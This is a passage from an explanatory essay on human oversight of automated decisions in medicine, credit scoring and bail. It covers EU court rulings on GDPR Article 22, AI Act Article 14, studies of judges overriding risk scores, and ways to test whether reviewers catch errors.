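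Liability seems to be a strong reason to keep a doctor involved, because a harmed patient can identify her, complain to her licensing board and claim on her insurance. With an automated renewal, Nonalgorithmic explains, responsibility may be spread across the developer, a doctor who reviewed earlier requests, the state, the pharmacy and the patient who accepted the terms. Utah's agreement preserves patients' right to sue, but Doctronic's terms cap damages and require individual arbitration, which could make that right hard to use. The company has malpractice insurance. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not yet worked out who is responsible, mostly because no one has brought the question to them.

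The eye test shows that a maker can accept liability without any doctor reading the image. A state could require every company whose software decides alone to do the same, and ban terms that cap damages. Adding a doctor to sign renewals she has no time to check would give patients someone to sue, but it would make her the moral crumple zone described earlier.

Liability can also distort the decisions of doctors who do have time. In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors were more likely to blame a radiologist for missing a problem if an AI had flagged it. A radiologist who knows this has a reason to accept doubtful flags and order more scans, even when her own judgement is better. If hospitals want doctors to override the AI when they have good reason to, the law has to protect doctors whose reasonable overrides turn out badly.

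A better reason for a doctor to make her own diagnosis is that she may catch the AI's mistakes, particularly with patients unlike those in its tests. As with the chess teams and experiments, her review helps only if she corrects more answers than she spoils, and the trials suggest that few doctors now manage this on written cases. She may do better with a patient in the room, because she can see things that aren't in the record. To test this, a hospital could pick cases at random, have doctors record their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and compare both with what the patient turns out to have.

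## Credit: when a score is already the decision

A lender deciding on a loan faces the same kind of threshold as a doctor deciding on blood thinners, but for the chance of default rather than a clot. The work usually has three parts. A credit bureau, a company that collects people's payment records, computes a score predicting whether the applicant will repay. The lender's software compares the score with a cut-off, often after adding facts such as income. Staff handle applications close to the cut-off and appeals from people the software refused.

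The cut-off is mostly a calculation about money. Let *q* be the probability that the applicant defaults, *G* the lender's gain if she repays and *L* its loss if she doesn't. Lending pays when (1 − *q*)*G* > *qL*, or

*q* < *G* / (*G* + *L*)

On a €10,000 loan, the lender might gain €800 if the borrower repays or lose €6,000 if she defaults. It should then lend when *q*, the probability of default, is below about 12%. An applicant who just misses that cutoff is refused because the lender doesn't expect to make money on people with her score, even though she still has roughly an 88% chance of repaying.

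It is hard to say when anyone decides about this particular applicant. Before she applied, statisticians at the bureau chose the data and the weights, and a manager at the lender picked the cut-off. Only arithmetic remains once she applies. Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that authority over people often begins before any final decision, when merit becomes a score and opportunity becomes a threshold. If the applicant complains, the bureau can reply that it only made a prediction, and the lender's clerk can reply that the score was too low.

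### The SCHUFA case

A lender refused a loan to a German woman, known in the court papers as OQ, after SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the decisions.

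OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in 2020. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the main legal question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

The question concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are three exceptions:

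- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards
- the person has explicitly consented

Under the first and third exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU read Article 22 as a general prohibition, so a company can break it even if nobody has invoked the right.

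Nobody disputed that SCHUFA computed its scores automatically, but it was less clear whether a score could count as a "decision" (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The judges interpreted the word broadly and held that it could, relying on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank refuses the loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. If a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, computing the score is already an automated decision about the applicant.

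The judges also worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, because it would have decided nothing. The bank might have to explain the score but couldn't, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates it.

The ruling closes that gap, but it makes the legal status of a score depend on what the lender does with it. Suppose SCHUFA sends the same low scores to two banks. One refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with those scores, while the other looks at bank statements and refuses 60. The score is a decision at the first bank and perhaps not at the second. When a score counts as a decision, Boardman and Lölfing point out in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, the bureau has to comply with Article 22, so it needs to know how its clients use its scores.

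The judgment did not ban credit scoring, since a bureau can still rely on one of the exceptions. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scores. That court had serious doubts, because the German provision regulated the use of a score and not its production.

### What a signature is worth

Having a bank employee click "refuse" under every low score is unlikely to help the bureau avoid Article 22. That employee would be the legal counterpart of Hawley's "warm body" at the Patriot console. Law360's commentary on the case, *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, interprets the ruling to mean that the scores were automated decisions even if people took part, because those people followed the score almost every time.

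The judges did not specify how many scores an employee must override, or how long she must spend on a file. A high rate of agreement with the scores would not show whether she or the score was making the decision. The same was true of the radiologists who accepted more and more of the flagged blood clots.

A bank could test whether its staff are really reviewing applications by giving them a few hundred old files with the scores removed. If they refuse 97% of those applicants without seeing the scores and 99% when they can see them, they are mostly deciding for themselves. If they refuse only 70% without the scores, the scores are strongly influencing the decisions, whoever signs them. The test is cheap, and its results would be better evidence for a regulator than a written policy of careful review.

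Getting this wrong can be expensive. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, links an €825 million fine on Uber to Article 22.

### An explanation the applicant can use

A mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman, CK, a contract that cost €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria indicated that she couldn't afford it. When she asked why, the bureau told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her even suggested that her credit was very good.

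An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the bureau had not explained enough. The bureau provided nothing further, and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling because it thought the bureau had already complied. CK went back to court, and the judges asked the CJEU what a proper explanation would contain.

The CJEU held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The words "actually applied" matter because CK's explanation did not match her result. The explanation must also be short and clear enough for the person to use, which rules out a complicated formula or a detailed description of every step. The court suggested that a bureau might instead tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

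For CK, this could have been a sentence such as "You would have passed if you had lived at your address for two more years." This kind of explanation is good because it reveals mistakes. Someone who has lived there for ten years will see at once that the record is wrong. It may also show her what to do next, if the bureau picks a fact she can change, such as a debt rather than her age. Ji describes research on "actionable recourse", which looks for changes within a person's control, and later work that checks whether the person could realistically make them.

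She can't tell from such an explanation whether the rule is fair. If two more years at one address would have been enough, she might reasonably ask why moving house should count against her. Whoever designed the score should answer that, and the employee who handles her complaint probably can't.

Bureaus worry that too much detail will reveal their methods to rivals or to people who want to cheat the score. The CJEU ruled that a bureau claiming a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the secret against the person's right to know. Austria had a rule that generally denied access whenever a business secret was at stake, and the CJEU found it incompatible with EU law.

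In 2025, SCHUFA announced a simpler version of its score, with 12 criteria that people can look up and add up themselves. A simple score may predict default slightly less well than a complicated one, but the people being scored can find errors more easily.

### Article 22 in late 2026

The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to loosen Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. It wanted to replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which companies may make them. The new wording would cover much the same cases, because the CJEU already treats Article 22 as a prohibition with exceptions.

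A company may automate a decision if this is "necessary" for a contract. A regulator can currently argue that an automated refusal isn't necessary when an employee could have decided instead. A smaller addition the Commission wanted could matter more, because it would apply the exception even if a person could have made the decision. That would remove the regulator's argument for nearly every loan.

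The member states' governments did not accept all of this. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early compromise that seemed to drop the changes to Article 22 (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). In a draft from May, the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the governments, kept the person's right but brought back the looser reading of "necessary". Under this draft, applicants could still ask for a human, give their view and contest the result.

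The governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Talks can begin only after the European Parliament settles its own position, which it expects to do in February, so the current Article 22 still applies.

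A separate EU law on consumer credit may do more for borrowers. Since 20 November 2026, it has entitled a consumer to an explanation, a chance to give her view and a review by a person whenever a lender's credit check involves automated processing. These duties apply even if the processing isn't the sole basis for the decision, so a lender can't escape them by having a person sign off. The AI Act also lists credit scoring as a high-risk use.

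### Reasons in America, safeguards in Britain

In the US, no federal statute requires a person to take part in a credit decision, and the regulations under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act expressly allow statistical scoring. Instead, a refused applicant is entitled to reasons. The lender must normally notify her within 30 days of receiving her completed application, and must either give the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them.

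Under these regulations, a lender that refuses an applicant has to name the factors that counted against her, such as late payments or too little income for the size of the loan. Telling her "You did not reach the qualifying score" is not enough. The rule applies to complicated models as well as simple ones, so a lender shouldn't use software whose refusals it can't explain.

Under a separate US law on credit reports, the lender must also name the bureau and tell the applicant that the bureau did not make the decision. In the EU, the law may now treat the bureau as having made the decision if the lender follows its score in almost every case. An American applicant can get a free copy of her report and dispute what is in it, and the bureau usually has 30 days to investigate. But she has no general federal right to have a person at the lender reconsider the decision.

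The Equal Credit Opportunity Act also bars discrimination by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. For decades, regulators applied it to "disparate impact" as well, meaning a neutral rule that harms one group more than others without a good enough business reason. In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered agencies to stop giving priority to such cases. In November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the credit regulations, proposed removing the disparate impact test from them. This matters for software, which may never be given an applicant's race but can still use facts closely linked to it. Without the test, someone would have to show that the lender meant to discriminate, which is hard to do from a model's weights.

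Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has now rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a lender can let software refuse applicants without qualifying for one of the three exceptions. Strict limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The lender must tell the applicant about the decision, let her respond to it and contest it, and bring in a person if she asks. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", so a token signature shouldn't remove these protections.

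| | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can software refuse a loan alone? | Only under an exception | Yes, with stricter rules for sensitive data | Yes |
| What must the applicant learn? | How the process used her data | That software made the decision, and how to respond | The specific main reasons |
| Can she ask for a human? | Yes | Yes | No general federal right |

In practice, the British and European systems are more alike than this suggests. An EU lender that relies on the contract exception also lets software refuse applicants and then offers them review by a person. The American system gives applicants something more concrete to check, but they must dispute errors in the credit bureau's records with the bureau themselves.

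### Do loan officers add anything?

A right to a human is worth more if the human makes better decisions. Two field experiments point in different directions.

For *Machine + Man* (2020), Costello, Down and Mehta worked with a company whose software recommends how much credit to give business customers. They gave a randomly chosen group of lenders a slider for adjusting the recommendation. Lenders with the slider had better lending results than those without it, so their adjustments seem to have contained useful information.

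In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams studied a lender that randomly assigned car loan applications to software or to human underwriters, the staff who approve or refuse loans. The loans the software approved earned about 10% more profit and had about 7% fewer defaults. If ten in every 100 loans approved by the underwriters defaulted, a little over nine in 100 approved by the software would. The software's advantage was larger on riskier and more complex loans, which a lender might naturally send to experienced staff.

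In the first experiment, people adjusted a machine's recommendation, while in the second they competed with a machine. The two groups probably also had different information. A shop's longtime supplier may have heard that the owner is ill or has just won a big contract. An underwriter looking at a stranger's car loan has mostly the same facts as the software, is worse at weighing them, and may also want to keep a car dealer happy.

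Neither experiment could show how many of the refused applicants would have repaid, because a lender only sees repayment on the loans it makes. Radiologists in breast screening get much better feedback on their mistakes. A lender could get some of the missing information by approving a small random sample of applicants just below the cut-off and seeing how many repay. Based on the figures above, it would expect to lose a little on each of these loans, which may be a reasonable price for finding out whether the cut-off is right.

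Average results can also hide differences between groups. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly Is Noise?*, found that credit scores predict default less accurately for minority and low-income applicants in the United States, mainly because their credit records contain less information. A better formula won't help much if that information is missing. Nor will a loan officer who only reviews the same records, though she might help if she collects other evidence, such as years of rent paid on time.

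*Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a human reviewer can be a source of unequal treatment as well as a protection against it. The paper covers the emergency loans that US businesses received during the pandemic. When small banks automated their lending, a larger share of it went to Black-owned businesses. The result may not carry over to ordinary credit, because the government guaranteed these loans and the banks had little reason to worry about default.

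### One applicant, three designs

Say a self-employed electrician applies for a €10,000 loan to buy a van. The lender's cut-off is a score of 600, and hers should be 625. But the credit bureau has listed an unpaid €300 phone bill from a previous tenant of her flat under her name, so her score is 540.

In the first design, software refuses everyone below 600 and a person hears appeals. The electrician gets her refusal within seconds. If the message mentions an unpaid phone bill, she knows that something is wrong. She sends her rental contract, and ten days later a reviewer approves the loan, but by then someone else may have bought the van. If the message gives only her score of 540, she may assume she is a bad risk and give up.

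In the second design, an employee reviews every refusal before it goes out. The electrician waits two days, and the employee spends ten minutes on her file. The phone bill looks like any other, so the employee confirms the refusal. The electrician may also have weaker rights under Article 22, since the lender can now argue that a person made the decision. The EU's new consumer credit rules would not help her, because they don't cover business loans.

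In the third design, employees review only borderline scores, from 570 to 599. Her score of 540 is below that range, so the software refuses her and nobody sees her file. If the phone bill had taken off 40 points instead of 85, her score would have been 585 and an employee would have looked at her file. Reviewing only scores near the cut-off selects people by their predicted risk, which has little to do with whether their records are correct.

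The invented figures below show how the designs might compare over 10,000 applications. The software refuses 3,000 of them, and 300 of those refusals are mistakes, meaning the lender would have approved the loan with the right facts. In the first design, 60 of these 300 applicants appeal, along with 140 of the other 2,700. In the third design, 600 applications fall in the band, including 90 of the 300 mistakes.

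| | Automatic refusal, then appeal | Review of every refusal | Review of borderline scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files a person reads | 200 | 3,000 | 600 |
| Time per file | 45 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Staff hours | 150 | 500 | 200 |
| Time to first answer | Seconds | Two days | Seconds, or a day in the band |
| Wrong refusals corrected | 45 of 300 | 60 of 300 | 36 of 300 |
| Loans approved by mistake | 7 | 54 | 20 |
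| What the electrician can contest | The record and the refusal | Little, unless the lender adds an appeal | Little, unless the lender adds an appeal |

Reviewing every refusal corrects the most mistakes here, but it takes more than three times as many hours as appeals and lets through far more loans the lender shouldn't have made. Appeals correct more mistakes per hour because people who know their records are wrong are more likely to appeal, and they bring evidence that wasn't in the file. An appeal is a kind of routing in which the applicant, rather than the software, sends the case to a person.

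The weakness is that 240 of the 300 wrongly refused applicants never appeal. If half of those 240 also appealed, reviewers working at the same success rate would correct 135 mistakes in 240 hours, more than twice as many as the full review. The lender can encourage appeals by giving clear reasons and an easy way to reply. The ruling on explanations and the right to a human depend on each other, because an applicant who doesn't know which fact led to her refusal can't dispute it with the reviewer.

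Even then, the people who appeal will tend to be those with time, confidence and a good command of the language. Applicants don't need any of these when an employee reviews every file. A lender could compare the people who appeal with all those it refuses, and phone a random sample of those who didn't appeal to find out whether they had grounds to.

A successful appeal to the lender also won't correct the bureau's record. Unless somebody removes the phone bill from it, the next lender will refuse the electrician too, much as an outdated entry in the military's target database could mislead the next planner.

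The lender could also catch the electrician's case before refusing her. Its software can recalculate each failing score with one negative entry removed at a time and flag applicants who would pass without that entry. The lender could then message her to ask whether the phone bill is hers. Some people will deny debts they owe, so an employee would still have to check the proof, but only for applicants who dispute an entry.

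## Bail scores and the EU AI Act: does a duty to oversee correct errors?

Bail judges in much of the United States also see a score. It predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again before the case ends, and it often comes with a recommendation to release or detain. Lenders tend to follow a low credit score almost automatically, but a judge may depart from a bail score for any reason. Bail is therefore a good place to study how trained people use the power to override. The results matter in Europe too, where the AI Act will require a human overseer with this power for many kinds of software.

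### Measuring an override

Court records will show a judge's mistake if she releases someone who then misses court, but nobody will ever know when she has detained someone who would have turned up. Lenders have the same problem with the applicants they refuse.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a way around this. They studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The software added up points for facts such as earlier convictions and age at first arrest, then recommended release or detention. Judges usually decided from a written report, before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes. The judges detained 12% of the people the software recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

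The method relies on the court's rota, which assigned judges almost at random to defendants arrested at the same time and place. It works in four steps:

1. Take all the defendants below some risk score. Some judges released nearly all of them, while others released fewer.
2. Plot each judge's misconduct rate (missed court dates and new arrests among the people she released) against the share she released. Extend the line to 100%. This estimates how much misconduct there would have been if everyone below that score had gone free.
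3. Repeat this for other scores, to learn how the software would have done at any release rate.
4. Compare each judge with the software at her own release rate.

The last step separates a judge's strictness from her skill. If a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, the fair comparison is with software that releases the 80 with the lowest scores. If 16% of her 80 misbehave and 14% of the software's 80 would have, her choice of whom to release raised the rate of misbehavior by two percentage points compared with the software's.

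On average, defendants' misconduct rates were 2.4 points higher under the judges' decisions than they would have been under the software's. About 90% of the judges did worse than the software when they overrode it. An estimated 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, though the true share could be as low as about 40%.

The results depend on extending those lines correctly. In a more cautious analysis that extended the lines only as far as the most lenient judge, the software still outperformed at least 87% of judges. A more sophisticated algorithm would have outperformed 95% of them.

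### What the better judges did differently

The other 10% did better than the software while overriding it about as often as their colleagues did, and at similar scores. Experience, sex, race and political party made no detectable difference, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges.

The judges differed mainly in how they used facts the software didn't have. The weaker judges were harsher on defendants with an address in another state or no telephone number, though neither fact did much to predict misconduct. They were more lenient than the better judges when court staff had noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim, even though such factors did predict misconduct. They also set money bail more often, while the better judges more often ordered supervision or conditions related to drugs and alcohol. In a survey, the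 better judges put more weight on mental health, addiction and what a defendant could afford, and the weaker ones put more on demographic factors such as race.

Weaker judges also reacted to cases that had nothing to do with the defendant in front of them. Their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the four shifts after they heard the case of someone charged with a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release. The better judges' release rate hardly changed after such cases.

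Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates are too noisy to identify the best individual judges reliably, although a judge's results in the first half of her cases did help to predict her results in the second half. A court could therefore more easily teach all its judges which extra facts are worth considering than let only the best 10% override the software.

Ben Green and Yiling Chen had found a similar pattern in experiments with online workers, published in 2019. Participants predicted how real defendants would behave. Those who saw a risk score predicted better than those who didn't, but still worse than the score alone. They were also bad at judging how accurate the score was, and it raised their estimates of risk more for Black defendants than for white ones. These experiments alone would be weak evidence about judges, because online workers have no legal training and nobody's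 freedom depends on their answers, but the court data show a similar pattern.

### Randomised trials with real judges

All the judges in the mid-Atlantic city saw the score, so that study can't show whether they would have done better without it. To find out, researchers have to show judges the score in some cases and hide it in others. A group at Harvard did this in Dane County, Wisconsin, with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a score that dozens of US jurisdictions use. It combines the defendant's age with eight facts about their criminal history.

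*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. Random assignment solves the problem of unseen outcomes because both groups should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released without bail. If judges who see the score release 20 fewer of those people without bail, they must have imposed unnecessary bail on about 20 more. Researchers can compare the errors in the two groups without knowing the total in either.

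Seeing the score made the judge agree with it about 6 percentage points more often, but the error rate didn't detectably change. Following the score in every case would have been worse than letting the judge decide without it, because it would have imposed bail on more people who didn't need it.

This seems to contradict the study of 62 judges, partly because the two studies measured different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed and asked who was better at picking out the risky people. In Dane County, the score was also stricter than the judge, so following it would have changed how many people got bail as well as which ones. The Dane County score may also have been worse.

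The final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), supports that second explanation. The score shifted decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, the share released without having to pay fell from 58% to 45%. Yet 28% of people in the group with the score were arrested for a new offence before their case ended, compared with 27% in the group without it. Missed court dates and days in jail didn't change significantly either. The researchers' best guess is that the score was bad at separating high risks from low ones, and that bail rarely changed what people did.

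In Utah, judges were much stricter than the same score recommended. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 first arrests there. When the PSA recommended release without bail, judges who couldn't see the score agreed in only about 20% of cases, and judges who could see it agreed in about 28%. So seeing the score made judges somewhat more lenient. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of research on AI in courts, concludes that such tools have so far had modest effects at most on bail and sentencing.

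### A judge weighs more than risk

One objection to all these comparisons is that a good decision depends on more than accurate prediction. A judge might release a single mother with a fairly high score because she would lose her job and perhaps her children if she spent a month in jail. If she then misses a court date, her release counts as an error in the study, even though the judge may have been right to take the risk.

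The objection is weaker in the mid-Atlantic city because the law there requires bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. About 91% of the judges still did worse than the software when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, in case judges cared more about serious crimes than missed court dates. At sentencing, however, judges may legitimately pursue several aims at once, so a count of new offences would be a poor measure of their work.

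Imai and colleagues make the objection more precise. A risk score predicts what a person will do if released without bail. It doesn't predict what bail would change. They divide defendants into four groups:

- people who would stay out of trouble either way
- people who would offend only if released without bail
- people who would offend either way
- people who would offend only if they got bail, perhaps because it made their lives worse

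Bail prevents a crime only in the second group, and two defendants with the same score can belong to different groups. In Dane County, an estimated 5% of arrested people were in the second group, so bail would have burdened most of the others with no benefit. In Utah, whether judges did better with the score depended on how much harm one assigns to unnecessary bail compared with a new crime. Giving that harm more weight made the score look better, because the score nudged strict judges towards release.

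In a later experiment, Green and Chen found that people who saw a risk score gave risk more weight in their decisions, even though they were free to consider other things. Seeing a score may therefore lead a judge to think less about the single mother's job, even if the judge is there to consider it.

Some overrides are still unjustified on any view of what bail is for, such as detaining more people because somebody else committed a murder last week.

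### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, relies on human oversight to deal with risks that remain after a high-risk system has been designed and tested. Its high-risk uses include credit scoring, hiring, some medical software and some tools for courts and police. Article 14 says that people must be able to oversee these systems "effectively" while they are in use. If a European court used a bail score that counted as high-risk AI, the requirements might work out like this:

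| The overseer must be able to | For a judge with a bail score |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong | Know which facts the score leaves out, such as mental illness |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Ask whether she would detain this person without the score |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know how many people with a score of 5 actually miss court |
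| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Release someone the software would detain |
| Interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar | Have the score switched off after a faulty update |

A simple points score might escape these rules, because the Act's definition of AI doesn't cover every program that adds up numbers.

The Act divides the work of oversight between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must design the system so that someone can oversee it, build in safeguards where this is technically feasible, and tell the deployer what else to set up. The deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works. If a judge has the authority to override a score but only two minutes per case, the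 court, as deployer, would probably be at fault rather than the software company.

The Act sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate, so some of the cases where a false match would do the most harm can be exempt.

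The word "separately" is important. Suppose each checker catches 60% of false matches. If they work independently, only 16% will get past both. If the second sees the first's approval and trusts it, nearly 40% may get past both. Even separate checkers will tend to make the same mistakes if they look at the same blurred photograph, just as reviewers of the Minab target could all rely on one outdated database.

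These rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that year, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, including credit scoring and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, which limits decisions made by software alone, Article 14 applies even when a person makes the final decision. But it mostly covers what the overseer is able to do and doesn't specify what share of the system's errors she has to catch. The judges in the mid-Atlantic city had training on the scoring system, a list of the facts behind each score and complete freedom to override it. These arrangements would have met much of Article 14, but nine in ten of the judges still made the results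 worse.

### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies that call for a person to oversee government software. He argued that people mostly can't do what these policies ask. They defer to software when it is wrong, override it when it is right, and can't reliably tell which is which.

The second flaw follows from the first. A government agency might struggle to defend letting software that makes serious mistakes run alone. Once the agency promises that an official will check every result, the software sounds acceptable, even if the official rarely catches a mistake. Green, quoted by Wilson and colleagues, writes that such policies "create a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms". When a decision harms someone, the agency and the software company can both blame the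 official.

Green wants to shift the burden of proof to the institution, not let software decide alone. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the decision is suitable for one and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case and reject it. Similarly, regulators don't let a company sell a new drug just because it promises that doctors will watch for side effects.

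The bail studies support his first point better than the second. They show that oversight often fails, but not that agencies would have rejected the software without it. Michigan's unemployment agency used its software to make many fraud accusations without human review, and those were wrong far more often than the ones a person had checked. If an agency is determined to use bad software, even a weak check may be better than none.

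### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the way an operator can absorb the blame for an accident. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly an aircraft whose behaviour they didn't understand. They made serious mistakes, and much of the public discussion focused on the pilots rather than on an automated system that had left them with so little practice and then left them to deal with the hardest problem when it switched off.

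In March 2018 an Uber test car driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking away from the road. Prosecutors charged her but not Uber, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was at fault, but so was Uber, which expected one person to stay alert for hours in a car that usually needed no help.

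Overseers notice when they have no real choice. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people watched a simulated delivery drone and had a few seconds to respond when it got into trouble. Software greyed out some of the six possible actions as unsafe. People left with only one action felt less responsible for a crash than those with two, four or six. They could also reject every option, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, perhaps because it wouldn't have saved the drone.

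The people with one option also made the best decisions, since the software left the right action available in every round except the last, when every action led to a crash. This is an argument for narrowing an overseer's choices, perhaps until she isn't needed, if her job is to prevent crashes, but giving her only one option defeats the purpose if she is there to take responsibility. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer "pseudo-choices" that make an overseer feel responsible without giving her real control.

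Blame can also shift from the person to the machine. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and didn't get a recommendation. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient raised the share of lenient decisions by 30 to 40%. Her results are consistent with the recommendation making leniency less risky for the judge, who can say she followed official advice if the defendant goes on to commit a crime.

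Judges seem to want protection from blame most just before an election. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then returned to their usual rate. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed. Making overseers feel accountable, as some people suggest for radiologists, may therefore make them more careful to avoid blame but no better at finding errors.

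### Can oversight be made to work?

Defenders of oversight can accept most of this evidence and still want the duty. The bail results come from courts that handed busy people a score and told them to use their judgement, so they don't show that better training, screens and feedback would fail. A tenth of the judges beat the software, and in Dane County removing the judge would have made decisions worse. Article 14 also puts duties on companies, which would have less reason to build in a stop button or explain their system's limits if no one had to oversee it.

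Green's proposal also faces a practical objection. If every agency must prove that oversight works before it can use an algorithm, many will continue to have people decide alone, which requires no such proof. The weaker judges in the mid-Atlantic city would presumably not get better at predicting misconduct if the court took the software away.

More recently, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge whether oversight is effective by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, not by whether somebody holds the title of overseer. They distinguish three levels of oversight. At the least demanding level, the overseer takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. At the next, she finds wrong outputs and decides whether to override them. The most demanding level is synergy, which requires her to correct the errors and leave the right answers alone.

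One approach treats the search for errors as a problem of detecting a signal in noise. An overseer can miss an error because the information she needs isn't there, because she doesn't notice it, or because she misreads it. If she does recognise an error, she may lack the authority, skill or time to act on it. These failures need different remedies. Training would not have helped the Patriot crew whose battery lacked the code for identifying friendly aircraft, but it might help a judge who reads too much into a missing phone number.

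Gaube and colleagues also point out that much oversight shouldn't happen case by case. A judge who sees one defendant at a time can't tell that a software update has raised everyone's score, but an analyst who looks at a month of scores can. They offer a template that records who watches what, which signals each overseer gets and what each may do in response. They tried it in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed a risk that two official overseers would each leave the work to the other. However, an agency can complete the template and still have reviewers who catch no errors.

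### Planting errors

An agency can test whether its reviewers catch errors by planting some. Airports test screeners in a similar way, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags.

Suppose a benefits agency uses software to label claims as honest or fraudulent, and an official checks each label. To test the official, the agency picks 2,200 old claims whose right answers it knows because investigators have since settled them. It labels 2,000 correctly and 200 incorrectly, then mixes them into her normal work over several months. She knows that tests happen but not which files are tests. The agency removes the test files before anyone receives a letter or loses a payment.

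The planted errors should resemble real ones, such as confusing two people with the same name or counting the same income twice. They should also be fairly rare, since an official who finds a mistake in every third file will look harder than usual.

If she corrects 60 of the 200 planted errors (30%) and changes 60 of the 2,000 right labels to wrong ones (3%), samples of this size put her true rates probably between 24% and 36% for the first and between 2.3% and 3.7% for the second.

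The agency also needs to know how often the software is wrong on live claims, which the test can't show because the agency chose the number of errors. It can find out by having investigators settle a random sample of them. If the software is wrong 5% of the time, the review condition from the chess section gives the result for every 2,000 claims. The second row shows what might happen if the agency gave the official a clearer screen and more time, then tested her again.

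| | Errors repaired (of 100) | Right answers spoiled (of 1,900) | Net change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test: catches 30%, spoils 3% | 30 | 57 | 27 fewer |
| After changes: catches 60%, spoils 1% | 60 | 19 | 41 more |

Given the first result, the official should stay only if each error she repairs does at least 1.9 times as much harm as each one she introduces. That is possible if she mainly clears honest people of false accusations and occasionally lets a fraud through. The agency should therefore count the two kinds of error separately and agree on how to weigh them before it sees the results. Otherwise, it could easily choose weights that justify whatever it already does.

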